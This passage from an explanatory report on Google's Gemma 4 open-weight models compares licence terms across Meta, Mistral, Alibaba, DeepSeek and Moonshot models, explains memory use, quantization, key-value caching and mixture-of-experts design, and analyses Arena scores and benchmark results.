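Muse Spark Open, a much larger model that Meta released in October, again came with conditions. Meta describes these as "limited commercial terms" in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) and says many developers can use the model for free. Riley (2026) reports in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* that a company selling the model as a hosted service needs a separate agreement once its gross revenue exceeds $20 million in a 12-month period. The licence also requires products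 to carry a "Built with Muse Spark Open" label and prohibits military and critical infrastructure uses.

The Llama clause applied to giant consumer platforms, which compete with Facebook and Instagram, while the new threshold in the Muse clause is aimed at companies that sell access to the model, as Meta now does itself. A large platform may put Muse Spark Open in its own app, but even a modest-sized hosting company has to negotiate. Meta named Together AI, Fireworks and several other hosts as partners on the day of release, so the bigger ones had presumably agreed terms already.

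### Mistral and the Chinese labs

Mistral's licences vary by model. It released Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B under Apache 2.0, then published Mistral Large 2 under a research licence and charged companies for commercial use. Mistral Large 3, which came later, is under Apache 2.0. Devstral 2, a large coding model from December 2025, has a modified MIT licence that gives no rights to companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue, while the smaller Devstral Small 2 is under Apache 2.0. VentureBeat's remark that firms chose Mistral to escape Gemma's terms is therefore true only of some Mistral models.

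Alibaba's licences have become more permissive. It released most of Qwen 2.5 under Apache 2.0 in 2024, but the 3B version was for non-commercial use only, and companies with more than 100 million monthly users needed a separate licence for the 72B version. From Qwen 3 onwards, Alibaba has put its main open models under Apache 2.0, including the Qwen 3.5 models that Gemma 4 competed with at launch. A company choosing between Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B therefore gets the same licence terms with either.

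DeepSeek also started with a custom licence. The licence for the original V3 included a list of prohibited uses that users had to pass on, much like earlier Gemma licences. DeepSeek used the MIT licence for R1 a month later and has used it since, including for V3.2. MIT is a few paragraphs long and requires only that people keep the copyright notice and the licence text with any copies. Unlike Gemma 4's Apache 2.0 licence, it doesn't mention patents, which gives Gemma 4 a slight edge with companies that worry about them. DeepSeek also explicitly allowed people to train other models on R1's output.

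Moonshot AI added one sentence to the MIT licence for Kimi K2.5. It requires any commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue to prominently display the name "Kimi K2.5". Nobody has to pay or ask permission. The clause could still be awkward for a company like Cursor, which built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, because a company selling its own model may not want to advertise that it started from someone else's.

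### Four users compared

The table below compares what the licences allow four example users to do. The start-up fine-tunes a model and sells a customer-service app. The platform had 800 million monthly users when each model came out, and earns well over $20 million a month. The hosting company sells access to open models and earns $50 million a year. The European firm, based in Lyon, uses a model on its own computers to read scanned invoices. The table covers only permission, and some of these models cannot read images.

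| Model and licence | Start-up | Platform with 800 million users | Hosting company with $50 million in revenue | European firm processing images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (Gemma Terms of Use) | Yes, but must pass on Google's rules | Yes, but must pass on Google's rules | Yes, but must bind its customers to Google's rules | Yes, within Google's use policy |
| Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer, Mistral Large 3, Qwen 3.5 (Apache 2.0) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
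| DeepSeek V3.2 (MIT) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K2.5 (modified MIT) | Yes | Yes, but must display the model's name | Yes | Yes |
| Devstral 2 (modified MIT) | Yes | No, unless Mistral sells it a licence | Yes | Yes, if it earns no more than $20 million a month |
| Mistral Large 2 (research licence) | No, unless it pays | No, unless it pays | No, unless it pays | No, unless it pays |
| Llama 4 (Llama 4 Community License) | Yes, with a label | Only if Meta agrees | Yes, with a label | No |
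| Muse Spark Open (Muse Model License) | Yes, with a label | Yes, with a label | Only under a separate agreement | Yes |

Meta, Mistral and Moonshot AI all set a revenue threshold of $20 million, but Meta counts revenue over a year and the other two count it over a month. The hosting company's revenue is $50 million a year, or about $4.2 million a month, which is far above Meta's limit and far below the others.

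All four of these users could already use Gemma 3, but the move to Apache 2.0 removed a set of duties and some doubt about the future. It also allowed uses that the old licence had ruled out for others, such as a publisher of adult fiction and perhaps the bank with its loan applications. If the old licence drove ordinary companies to Mistral and Qwen, as VentureBeat argued, it was mainly because complying with it was troublesome and uncertain.

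### Whether Gemma 4 is open source

Google headed the relevant part of its launch post "An open-source license" and pointed out in a second post that the Open Source Initiative had approved Apache 2.0. Both statements are correct about the licence. Some of the press reported that Gemma itself had moved from open weights to open source, a claim many in the open-source movement would dispute.

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) is the non-profit that maintains the best-known definition of open-source software. Ordinary software qualifies if its source code has an approved licence, because a programmer who has the code can see how the program works and rebuild it. But nobody can learn what a model was trained on by reading 30.7 billion weights. Critics therefore compare a model like Gemma 4 to a finished program that a company gives away without the source code.

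In October 2024 the OSI published a separate definition for AI. People must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose, and to make that possible its developer has to provide three things:

1. The parameters.
2. The complete code used to train and run the system.
3. Enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

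Gemma 4 meets the first requirement. It fails the second because Google has not published the full training code, and the third because Google describes the data only in broad categories. The Apache 2.0 licence does not make up for these omissions. When the OSI tested a draft of its definition on existing models, Mixtral failed despite having the same licence as Gemma 4. One of the few models that passed was T5, which Google published in 2019 with its code and data.

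The OSAI Index, a site that grades AI models on their openness, takes a similar approach. One of its many criteria is whether approved licences cover the whole project, including the data sources and training code. Llama 4 does badly by that standard too, and its licence is not an approved one.

Defenders of open weights reply that people adapt a model by working on its weights. A developer who wants to adapt Gemma 4 to Bulgarian law fine-tunes the weights, and would gain little from the original data without the money to repeat the training. Apache 2.0 defines source as "the preferred form for making modifications", which for most developers means the weights. Companies also cannot lawfully publish much of their training data, such as licensed books or personal data, so a strict rule might leave only a handful of models that qualify as open source.

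The reply is convincing about modifying a model but much weaker about studying one. A researcher needs the training data, or at least a list of what it contains, to check whether Gemma 4 was trained on a medical exam, which would make a high score on that exam meaningless. An author who suspects that Google used her novel needs the same information. The point about unlawful publication also doesn't apply to the OSI's definition, which requires a detailed description of the data but allows data that cannot be shared to be withheld. Critics such as the Software Freedom Conservancy attacked that concession and wanted the data itself. "Open weights" remains a more accurate name for Gemma 4 than "open source".

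The EU's AI Act excuses developers of free and open-source models from some of its documentation duties, unless the models are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. To qualify, developers must release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights and information about its design and use, but they need not publish the training data. Gemma 4 can therefore count as open source under EU law without meeting the Open Source Initiative's definition. The European Commission's guidelines exclude licences with user thresholds, such as Llama 4's.

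### What would show that licences change adoption

A rise in Gemma's popularity after April 2026 would not be enough to show that the less restrictive licence attracted developers. Gemma 4 is a better model than Gemma 3, and any new release from Google attracts attention. Many developers also used open-weight models under more restrictive terms. Google counted more than 100,000 variants of Gemma by the day Gemma 4 launched, and Llama was developers' favourite base for new models in 2024 despite its licence.

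The effect of a licence is easier to see in models that differ in little else, and Qwen 2.5 comes close to providing that comparison. Alibaba released the 1.5B, 3B and 7B versions on the same day, with the same design and similar training, but only the 3B was closed to commercial use. If companies pay attention to licences, the 3B should appear in fewer commercial products than would otherwise be expected for its size. The 72B version allows a second test. Its limit of 100 million users affected almost nobody directly, so if companies chose the 32B instead, which was under Apache 2.0, they were probably avoiding the legal review, as VentureBeat described for Gemma. However, some companies would have avoided the 72B because it needs more hardware.

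Download counts are a poor measure for either test, because students and hobbyists download models without reading the terms. It would be better to look at companies with legal departments and how long they take to start using a new model. Lambert expected legal approval to slow companies down, so Apache 2.0 might save companies weeks without changing which ones eventually adopt Gemma.

Google could best test the licence's effect by re-releasing Gemma 3 under Apache 2.0. Nothing else about the model would change, so any new interest from companies in a model more than a year old would have to come from the licence. Without that test, the best evidence would come from the companies that rejected Gemma 3 on legal grounds. If most of them have stayed with Qwen since April 2026, Lambert's explanation, that engineers stick with the tools they know, would fit better than VentureBeat's.

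## Model sizes and the hardware they need

Anyone may run Gemma 4 under its Apache 2.0 licence, but they need a machine with enough memory to hold the model. With quantization, the 31B model fits on a consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes (GB) of memory, and E2B fits in about 1 GB on a phone. The largest open models each need several data-centre chips.

Google achieved this partly by keeping the models small and partly through design choices that save memory or time. Few of those choices are new. *Gemma 4 31B and 26B A4B*, a Weekly Kaitchup newsletter article on how the two larger models work and how much memory they need, called them "very standard" and expressed mild disappointment.

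### Fitting the weights into memory

A graphics card produces text quickly only if the model's weights are in the card's own memory. 31B has 30.7 billion parameters, which take up about 61 GB at 16 bits, or two bytes, each. Published figures are somewhat higher, mostly because they include different amounts of overhead. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* gives 64.0 GB, Google's documentation gives 69.9 GB, and vLLM, a popular program for running models, lists 75 GB. Consumer cards don't have that much memory, so people who run 31B at home use a quantized version.

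A common 4-bit format, Q4_0, divides the weights into blocks of 32 and stores one scale for each block and a 4-bit code for each weight. Four bits allow only 16 values, so if the values in a block run from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, a weight of 0.34 becomes 0.3. The 16-bit scale adds half a bit per weight, for a total of 4.5 bits. At that rate, the 31B model would need 17.3 GB. The technical report lists 19.2 GB, or about five bits per weight, presumably because some parts of the model keep more precision.

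Each rounding error is small, but the errors can add up over 60 layers of calculation. Google's June 2026 post *Gemma 4 QAT models* reports that the versions trained with simulated rounding give better results than ones rounded after training, although rounding after training is simpler and already preserves quality well.

Google made a separate format for phones. It stores some parts of E2B and E4B at 2 bits per parameter and keeps what Google calls the "core reasoning layers" at higher precision. It also fixes in advance some settings that a phone would otherwise recalculate while running the model.

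### The key-value cache

A model's weights take up a fixed amount of memory, but its key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for the text so far, grows with every token.

A language model is a stack of layers, and each token passes through all of them. In every layer, a step called attention lets the token draw on earlier tokens. In "The parcel that Anna ordered on Monday has not arrived", the model has to connect "arrived" with "parcel". Each layer therefore computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. The key determines how relevant the token is to later tokens, and the value holds the information they take from it. Neither list changes afterwards, so software keeps both in the cache instead of recalculating them for each new token.

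The key-value cache can take more memory than the model's weights. The Weekly Kaitchup calculates that, at 16 bits per number, one token's key and value take 8,192 bytes in each layer of the 31B model that attends to the whole text. If all 60 layers stored that much for a full context window of 262,144 tokens, the cache would take 129 GB, about twice as much as the weights.

Gemma 4 avoids this because only ten of its 60 layers, the global layers, use the whole text. The other 50, the local layers, use only the last 1,024 tokens, or a page or two. Software can discard a local layer's older keys and values, so that part of the cache soon stops growing. The newsletter's total for the full window is 22.3 GB, of which the local layers account for less than 1 GB.

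The layers repeat in a fixed pattern of five local layers followed by one global layer, except in E2B, which has four local layers for each global one. E2B and E4B use a shorter local window of 512 tokens. They also save memory by sharing the cache between layers. In E2B, 20 of the 35 layers reuse another layer's keys and values, and in E4B 18 of the 42 do. E2B's cache for 32,000 tokens takes up only 0.05 GB, according to the technical report.

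A local attention layer working on page ten of a contract can't look up a name from page one. It gets the name only indirectly, through what the global layers have passed on. Maarten Grootendorst of Google DeepMind compares this to a game of telephone, in which a message loses detail each time someone repeats it. Unlike some Gemma 3 models, Gemma 4 always ends on a global layer, so the last step before the model picks a word can draw on the whole text.

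### Where the 37.5% saving comes from

In the 12B, 26B-A4B and 31B models, the global layers use the same list of numbers as both key and value. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* says that this shrinks their part of the cache by 37.5%, but doesn't show the calculation. The saving is less than the 50% that would be expected from storing one list instead of two because of how the model keeps track of word order.

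Attention on its own doesn't account for word order, so it can't distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". To mark a token's position, the model treats each pair of numbers in the token's key as an arrow on a flat surface and turns it by an angle that depends on the position. Some pairs turn a lot from one token to the next and others hardly at all. According to Grootendorst, models tend to use the pairs that turn least for meaning, and over a very long text even small turns add up and blur that meaning. Gemma 4's global layers therefore turn only a quarter of the pairs.

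Values carry content and don't need a position, so the model doesn't rotate them. Three quarters of each key are therefore identical to the value, and one quarter differs. If a full list counts as 1, the software has to store:

- the unrotated list, which serves as the value and as three quarters of the key: 1
- the rotated quarter of the key: 0.25

That makes 1.25 instead of 2, a reduction of 37.5%. In the 31B model, each global layer stores 2,560 numbers per token instead of 4,096.

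This saving narrows the memory gap between Gemma 4 31B and its closest rival, Qwen 3.5 27B. The Weekly Kaitchup estimated that, with 16-bit weights and a full context window, Gemma would need about 85 GB and Qwen about 73 GB, but it counted Gemma's keys and values separately. Subtracting 37.5% of the global cache, or about 8 GB, reduces the gap from 12 GB to 4 GB. Users get this saving only if their software supports it, because a program written for separate keys and values will store both in full.

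### What fits on a 24 GB card

The technical report's figures for text-only use are enough to work out what 31B needs:

| | Memory |
|---|---|
| Weights at 16 bits | 64.0 GB |
| Weights, quantized | 19.2 GB |
| Cache for 32,000 tokens, at 8 bits per number | 1.1 GB |
| Quantized weights plus cache | 20.3 GB |

A 24 GB card therefore has 3.7 GB left after a prompt of about 24,000 words. The software uses some of that, and so does the image encoder if the user wants to send pictures.

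The remaining memory is available for longer inputs, and how long they can be depends heavily on the cache design. If the software needs 1 GB for itself, the card has room for roughly 130,000 tokens with an 8-bit cache and shared keys and values, but only about 36,000 with a 16-bit cache and no sharing. Both are far below the advertised 256K, so using the whole window requires a bigger card.

Google says the unquantized 31B model fits on one 80 GB H100. The weights do fit, with about 16 GB left over, but The Weekly Kaitchup recommends a 96 GB card for a full-length input at 16 bits.

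GLM-5, one of the Chinese models that led Gemma 4 on Google's own chart, has 744 billion parameters, too many to run on an ordinary desktop computer however heavily its weights are quantized. At 4.5 bits each, the weights need 744 × 4.5 / 8 = 418.5 GB before any cache, which takes six H100s or 18 consumer cards of 24 GB. At 16 bits, they need 1,488 GB, or 19 H100s.

### Why a mixture of experts saves time but not space

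Google's 26B-A4B has 30 layers, each with its own 128 experts and a router, a small network that scores the experts for each token. In each layer, the eight experts with the highest scores process the token. The layer adds up their results, giving more weight to those with higher scores, and also adds the result of a shared expert that processes every token. This shared expert is three times the size of the others, and Grootendorst says it is meant to hold general knowledge.

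Each token therefore uses about 15% of the model's parameters. The next token uses a different 15%, which the software can't identify until the routers have scored that token. Over a few paragraphs, the model may well use most of its experts. If they were on a disk, the computer would have to fetch some of them for every token in every layer, and the user would spend most of the time waiting. All the experts are therefore kept in memory, so 26B-A4B needs 16.2 GB when quantized, only 3 GB less than 31B.

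The gain in speed is much larger. When one person is using a model, its speed usually depends mainly on how fast the card can read weights from memory, because the card has to read every active weight for each token. A fast consumer card reads about 1,000 GB per second. For the quantized 31B, it has to read 19.2 GB per token, which limits it to about 52 tokens per second. For 26B-A4B, it reads only 2.8 GB, so the limit is about 360. Actual speeds are lower for both, but the MoE model is still much faster.

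This is also why companies can sell access to enormous models at reasonable prices. GLM-5 has 40 billion active parameters, so at 4.5 bits it reads about 22.5 GB per token, not much more than Gemma 4 31B does. The expensive part is the 418.5 GB of fast memory needed to hold the whole model. A hosting company can spread that cost over thousands of customers who share one copy, while someone running the model at home pays for all of it.

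Each conversation needs its own cache, and 26B-A4B's is a quarter the size of 31B's. The Weekly Kaitchup estimates that a 96 GB card could handle eight or nine full-length requests at once to the unquantized 26B-A4B, but only one to 31B.

### Per-layer embeddings in E2B and E4B

E2B has 5.1 billion parameters in total, but Google counts only 2.3 billion as "effective". Most of the difference is in lookup tables.

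Every language model first looks up each token in a table to get a list of numbers called an embedding. E2B's main table has 1,536 numbers for each of its 262,144 tokens. E2B also has a smaller table for each of its 35 layers, with 256 numbers per token. Together, the smaller tables hold 262,144 × 256 × 35 numbers, or about 2.35 billion, which is nearly half of the model's parameters.

For any one token, however, the software needs only one row from each table, or 35 × 256 = 8,960 numbers. It can fetch them all at the start because the token alone determines which rows it needs, so the tables can stay in the phone's flash storage. Experts in an MoE can't stay there, even though most of them are idle at any moment, because the choice of experts in each layer depends on calculations in the layers before it.

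In each layer, the model adjusts how much of the 256 numbers to use, expands them to the full 1,536 and adds them to the previous layer's result. This restores information about the original token, such as that it was "bank" and not "shore", which the model would otherwise have to preserve through every earlier layer. Grootendorst says this makes the existing layers more efficient.

The tables also explain why Google publishes such different memory figures for the same model. Its documentation gives 11.4 GB for E2B at 16 bits, including the tables. The technical report gives 4.6 GB, which counts only the 2.3 billion effective parameters at two bytes each. At launch, Google's *Bring state-of-the-art agentic skills to the edge with Gemma 4* (2026) said E2B could run in under 1.5 GB on some devices. The phone format released in June reduced that to about 1 GB, or 0.84 GB for text alone.

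A model that fits on a device may still run slowly. Google measured E2B on a Raspberry Pi 5 reading 133 tokens per second and writing 7.6. The Pi would need about 15 seconds to read a 1,500-word letter and 26 seconds to write a 150-word reply. In thinking mode, 2,000 tokens of reasoning would add more than four minutes. E2B ran much faster on a Qualcomm processor with a dedicated AI unit, reading 3,700 tokens per second and writing 31.

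### The drafter

By May 2026 Google had also released a small extra model, called a drafter, for each of the four launch models. The one for E2B has 76 million parameters and the one for 31B has 500 million. A drafter speeds up writing by guessing ahead:

1. The drafter proposes the next few tokens, one after another.
2. The main model checks all of them in a single pass.
3. The main model keeps the proposals up to the first one it disagrees with, replaces that one with its own choice and discards the rest.

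When a shop's chatbot has written "If you have any", the drafter can easily predict "further questions, please", and the main model confirms those words together instead of producing them one by one. Checking adds little time because the card reads the main model's weights once per pass, whether it checks one token or five. The drafter also reuses the main model's cache and latest calculations, so it doesn't have to process the prompt again.

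Google promises the same quality as without the drafter, because the main model checks every token the drafter proposes. InfoQ's *Gemma 4 Multi-Token Prediction Delivers up to ~3x Faster Token Generation* (2026) puts the maximum speedup at about three times. The speedup should be smaller on text that is hard to predict, since the main model will reject more of the drafter's guesses.

The method works less well for 26B-A4B. One token needs eight experts in a layer, but five drafted tokens might need up to 40 different ones, so the card has to read more weights to check them. Google's *Speed-up Gemma 4 with Multi-Token Prediction* warns that on some hardware the drafter may not speed up this model at all for a single user. With many users at once, more of the tokens share the same experts, which reduces the problem.

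### Images and sound in the 12B model

The 12B model works without encoders. Nearly all of the 35 million parameters in its image step come from two simple operations.

A patch of 48 by 48 pixels with three colour values per pixel is a list of 6,912 numbers. The language model works with lists of 3,840 numbers, so one multiplication converts the patch to that length, using 6,912 × 3,840, or about 26.5 million, parameters. To record where the patch belongs in the picture, the model has one table for columns and one for rows, each with 1,120 entries of 3,840 numbers, and adds the matching entries to the converted patch. The tables contain another 8.6 million parameters. Sound needs no such tables because it already comes in order. Each slice of 40 milliseconds consists of 640 measurements of the sound wave, which the model converts in the same way.

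Gemma 4 12B has no image encoder, which saves the roughly 1.1 GB that the larger models' encoder takes up at 16 bits. Grootendorst, in *A Visual Guide to Gemma 4 12B*, names two other benefits. The language model can start processing sooner because it doesn't wait for an encoder. Developers can also fine-tune the whole system together, whereas they usually leave the other models' encoders unchanged. He recommends 12B for cards with 12 to 16 GB of memory.

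In exchange, the language model has to interpret the picture by itself, and some evidence suggests that this hurts accuracy. Users can set the maximum number of tokens per image, from 70 to 1,120. When Google cut the limit from 1,120 to 280 in a document-reading test, 12B's error score rose from 0.164 to 0.408, while that of the much smaller E4B, which has an encoder, rose only from 0.181 to 0.307. The highest setting is probably best for reading invoices with 12B.

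A one-minute video at one frame per second takes up 4,200 tokens of context at the lowest setting and would take up 67,200 at the highest.

### The hardware for training

Google trained Gemma 4 on its own AI chips, called TPUs. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* lists 4,096 v6e chips for E2B, 6,144 each for E4B and 26B-A4B, and 10,240 for 31B. Google trained 12B on 12,288 older v4 chips. These counts don't show what Google spent, because the cost also depends on how long each run took. Because training takes so many chips, people who download Gemma adapt the finished weights instead of training their own from scratch.

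Adapting a model takes far more memory than running it, according to Google's documentation. Full fine-tuning stores several extra numbers for each parameter to work out how to change it, so a 24 GB card that runs the 31B model comfortably could not retrain all of it. Many developers therefore use LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones.

### Launch-day models compared

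The table below covers the open models that Google, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba offered on 2 April 2026, leaving out older generations. The figures in the last column, except those for Gemma, are estimates that assume 4.5 bits per parameter and short inputs. An "80 GB chip" is a data-centre chip such as the H100.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Context window | Inputs | Least hardware |
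|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 5.1B | 2.3B effective | 128K | Text, images, video, audio | Phone or Raspberry Pi 5 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 8B | 4.5B effective | 128K | Text, images, video, audio | Phone |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 25.2B | 3.8B | 256K | Text, images, video | 24 GB card |
| Gemma 4 31B | 30.7B | All | 256K | Text, images, video | 24 GB card |
| Llama 4 Scout | 109B | 17B | 10M | Text, images | One 80 GB chip |
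| Llama 4 Maverick | 400B | 17B | 1M | Text, images | Three 80 GB chips |
| Ministral 3 (three sizes) | 3B to 14B | All | 256K | Text, images | Phone to 12 GB card |
| Mistral Small 4 | 119B | About 6B | 256K | Text, images | One 80 GB chip |
| Mistral Large 3 | 675B | 41B | 256K | Text, images | Five 80 GB chips |
| Qwen 3.5, small (four sizes) | 0.8B to 9B | All | 256K | Text, images, video | Phone to 8 GB card |
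| Qwen 3.5 27B | 27B | All | 256K | Text, images, video | 24 GB card |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 35B | 3B | 256K | Text, images, video | 24 GB card |
| Qwen 3.5 122B-A10B | 122B | 10B | 256K | Text, images, video | One 80 GB chip |
| Qwen 3.5 397B-A17B | 397B | 17B | 256K | Text, images, video | Three 80 GB chips |

Google was the only one of the four companies with no model that needed more than a 24 GB card. Alibaba and Mistral each had a model of around 120B parameters that fits on one 80 GB chip when quantized. The Gemma model that disappeared from Jeff Dean's post was about the same size. Neither of Meta's Llama 4 models fits on a consumer card. Someone who wanted to run a new model on a gaming PC that April was choosing mainly between Google and Alibaba.

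Many laptops have 8 to 12 GB of graphics memory, which is more than Google's E4B needs but too little for its 26B-A4B. Qwen 3.5 9B and the 14B version of Ministral 3 suited those laptops, but Google had no comparable model until it released Gemma 12B in June. That model needs 7.65 GB when quantized.

The two smallest Gemma models are the only models in the table that accept audio. Llama 4 Scout has by far the longest context window, at ten million tokens, but its key-value cache would fill a single chip's memory long before the input reached that length.

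### What each size is good for

E2B and E4B suit short, well-defined jobs that have to work offline or keep data on the device, such as transcribing a voice note or sorting messages. The 12B model brings similar abilities to laptops, with better answers and a longer context window. Of the two largest models, 26B-A4B is the better choice when speed matters or many people share one machine. Google recommends 31B for quality and as a base for fine-tuning. The two score similarly on many tests, but on difficult command-line tasks 31B scores 36% and 26B-A4B scores 14%.

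Fine-tuning can make up for small size when the task is narrow, because the model doesn't need knowledge of unrelated subjects. *Google DeepMind Releases CellGemma, an Open Model for Cell Drug Response* (Razzaq, 2026) describes a version of Gemma 4 that predicts how cells respond to drugs.

General knowledge is harder to compress. Google DeepMind warns that the Gemma 4 models "are not knowledge bases" and may struggle with open-ended or highly complex tasks. A search tool lets the model look up facts it doesn't contain. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, search raised the score of 26B-A4B from 8.7% to 17.2% and that of 31B from 19.5% to 26.5%. Search helps less with long programming jobs, where the model has to keep track of a plan over many steps.

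Small models are also worse at using long inputs, even when the inputs fit. On GraphWalks, a test in which the model has to follow links through a large network described in the prompt, E2B scored 4.1 out of 100 and 31B scored 82.3. Longer inputs can hurt the bigger models too. When the Gemma Team gave 12B, 26B-A4B and 31B the whole grammar book instead of half, their translations got worse in five of six comparisons. For many documents, it may be better to pick out the relevant chapters than to pay for enough memory to load everything.

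A company that finds Gemma 4 31B too weak has no larger Gemma model to move up to. It can pay for Gemini, or it can rent or buy an 80 GB chip and run a 120B model from Alibaba or Mistral.

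## How Gemma 4 performs against other open models

Google made two claims about the quality of Gemma 4 that require different comparisons. Hassabis called the models the best open ones for their size, which can be tested by comparing Gemma 4 31B with models of similar size, such as Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 27B. Google also wrote that Gemma 4 outcompetes models 20 times its size, and testing that requires much larger models, such as GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5.

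Gemma 4's ranking among open models depends on the kind of work. In April 2026, Arena's voters rated Gemma 4 31B above Qwen 3.5 27B in chat, but Qwen did slightly better in a broad set of tests by the firm Artificial Analysis. Gemma 4 31B was also close to the largest open models in chat, but well behind them in the broader tests. By December, several models of about the same size had overtaken it, and one with 7 billion parameters had matched it.

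### How Arena turns votes into scores

Visitors to Arena vote between two anonymous answers to a question of their own, and the site turns the votes into an Elo score for each model, a system that chess players also use. The score means nothing by itself, but the gap between two scores predicts how a vote between those models will go:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is one model's lead over the other in points, and P is the probability that a voter prefers the leader. P is 50% when the two models have the same score and 91% when one leads by 400 points.

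On launch day, 31B scored 1451, which put it third among open models, and 26B-A4B came sixth with 1441. GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 were ahead of 31B by only a few points, with 1456 and 1455 on Google's comparison chart. Models from the companies that the press named as Google's rivals scored lower. By the formula, voters would prefer 31B to Mistral Large 3 (1416) 55% of the time, to Qwen 3.5 27B (1404) 57% of the time and to gpt-oss-120b (1354) 64% of the time.

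By 19 June the Chinese labs had released newer models. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* lists the scores of the leading open models on Arena that day, each with a 95% margin of error. The last column below applies the formula to those scores.

| Model | Total parameters | Score | Votes 31B should win against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 | 744B | 1475 ± 6 | 47% |
| GLM 5.2 (Max) | 744B | 1471 ± 10 | 47% |
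| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 1,000B | 1466 ± 5 | 48% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1,000B | 1460 ± 5 | 49% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Thinking | 1,600B | 1458 ± 5 | 49% |
| GLM 5 | 744B | 1457 ± 5 | 49% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1,600B | 1456 ± 5 | 49% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31B | 1451 ± 8 | |
| Kimi K2.5 Thinking | 1,000B | 1450 ± 4 | 50% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B-A17B | 397B | 1444 ± 4 | 51% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 26B | 1438 ± 8 | 52% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Thinking | 284B | 1436 ± 5 | 52% |
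| Gemma 3 27B | 27B | 1366 ± 4 | 62% |

Seven entries scored above 31B, all of them Chinese, though two are the same DeepSeek model with and without thinking. GLM 5.1, which has 24 times as many parameters as 31B, led it by 24 points. With that lead, it would win about 53 of every 100 votes against 31B, since 1 / (1 + 10^(−24/400)) is about 0.53. Claude Fable 5, the best closed model on the site with 1508 points, would win 58.

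Some of these gaps fall within the margins of error. The range for 31B, 1443 to 1459, overlaps with those of Kimi K2.6, GLM 5 and both DeepSeek V4 Pro entries. Only GLM 5.1, GLM 5.2 and MiMo V2.5 Pro, from the phone maker Xiaomi, were clearly ahead.

Gemma 4 31B had the same score in June as on launch day, but it fell from third to eighth among open models and from 27th to 43rd overall. Many models have nearly the same score, so a few new releases can push a model far down the ranking. The score is therefore a better guide than the rank to how a model compares with its rivals.

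### What Arena's votes measure

Arena's voters can ask whatever they like, in any language. They are good judges of qualities that a fixed test can hardly measure, such as whether an apology to a customer sounds sincere or an explanation is easy to follow. A high Arena score is therefore relevant evidence for someone who wants a chatbot, despite warnings that companies can game the ranking.

Voters are worse at judging whether an answer is correct. Someone who asks how two medicines interact usually doesn't know, and may well vote for the better-written answer. Many questions are also easy enough for both models to answer correctly, so people choose based on length, tone or layout. Easy questions therefore narrow the gap between good models' scores. Two models could win the same number of votes on recipes and holiday plans even if one solves twice as many hard programming problems.

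Most Arena votes also follow a short exchange. Few visitors ask a model to work through 200 files, fix a bug and check the result, and fewer still would inspect the outcome, so a company that wants an agent for such work learns little from Arena. Gemma 4 and the large Chinese models differ most on this kind of work.

### Google's own test results

In a fixed test, every model answers the same questions, and its answers are checked against known ones or, if it wrote a program, by running it to see whether it works. The technical report gives these scores, in per cent, with thinking mode switched on for the Gemma 4 models.

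| Test | What the model has to do | 31B | 26B-A4B | 12B | E4B | E2B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | Answer multiple-choice questions on academic subjects | 85.2 | 82.6 | 77.2 | 69.4 | 60.0 | 67.6 |
| MMMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions in many languages | 88.4 | 86.3 | 83.4 | 76.6 | 67.4 | 70.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 84.3 | 82.3 | 78.8 | 58.6 | 43.4 | 42.4 |
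| AIME 2026 | Solve problems from an American school maths competition | 89.2 | 88.3 | 77.5 | 42.5 | 37.5 | 20.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | Write short programs for contest problems | 80.0 | 77.1 | 72.0 | 52.0 | 44.0 | 29.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer expert questions without a search tool | 19.5 | 8.7 | 5.2 | – | – | – |
| MMMU Pro | Answer questions about diagrams, charts and photographs | 76.9 | 73.8 | 69.1 | 52.6 | 44.2 | 49.7 |
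| MRCR v2 | Pick out one of eight similar passages in a long text | 66.4 | 44.1 | 43.4 | 25.4 | 19.1 | 13.5 |
| Tau2, telecom | Solve a simulated customer's phone problem with software tools | 69.3 | 43.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 19.7 | 3.1 |
| Terminal Bench Hard | Complete difficult jobs by typing commands into a computer | 36.0 | 14.0 | 18.0 | 8.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |

Google's product page has a similar table, but the row labelled "MMMLU", the multilingual test, contains the MMLU Pro scores. It lists 85.2 for 31B, whose actual MMMLU score is 88.4. The page also gives lower scores than the technical report on a retail version of Tau2, with 57.5 instead of 67.1 for E4B and 29.4 instead of 34.6 for E2B.

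Each GPQA Diamond question has four possible answers, so a model that guesses would average 25%. E2B's 43.4% is less than halfway from there to 31B's score. AIME has 30 problems a year, so each is worth 3.3 points, and the difference between 31B and 26B-A4B is less than a third of one problem.

A model can also do well on a test because the questions were in its training data, and outsiders can't check Google's statement that it filtered them out. AIME 2026 is the most reassuring result here, since the competition took place in February 2026 and Google's pre-training data ends in January 2025. GPQA Diamond has been on the internet since 2023, so its questions could have been in that data.

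In the first few rows of the table, 26B-A4B scores almost as well as 31B, but it falls far behind in the lower rows, where the tasks involve searching a long text or carrying out many steps in the right order. The 12B model beats 26B-A4B on both Tau2 telecom and Terminal Bench Hard with half as many total parameters, so developers who want a small agent may not get a better one by choosing the larger file. One possible reason for 12B's lead is that it uses all of its parameters for each token, while 26B-A4B uses only 3.8 billion.

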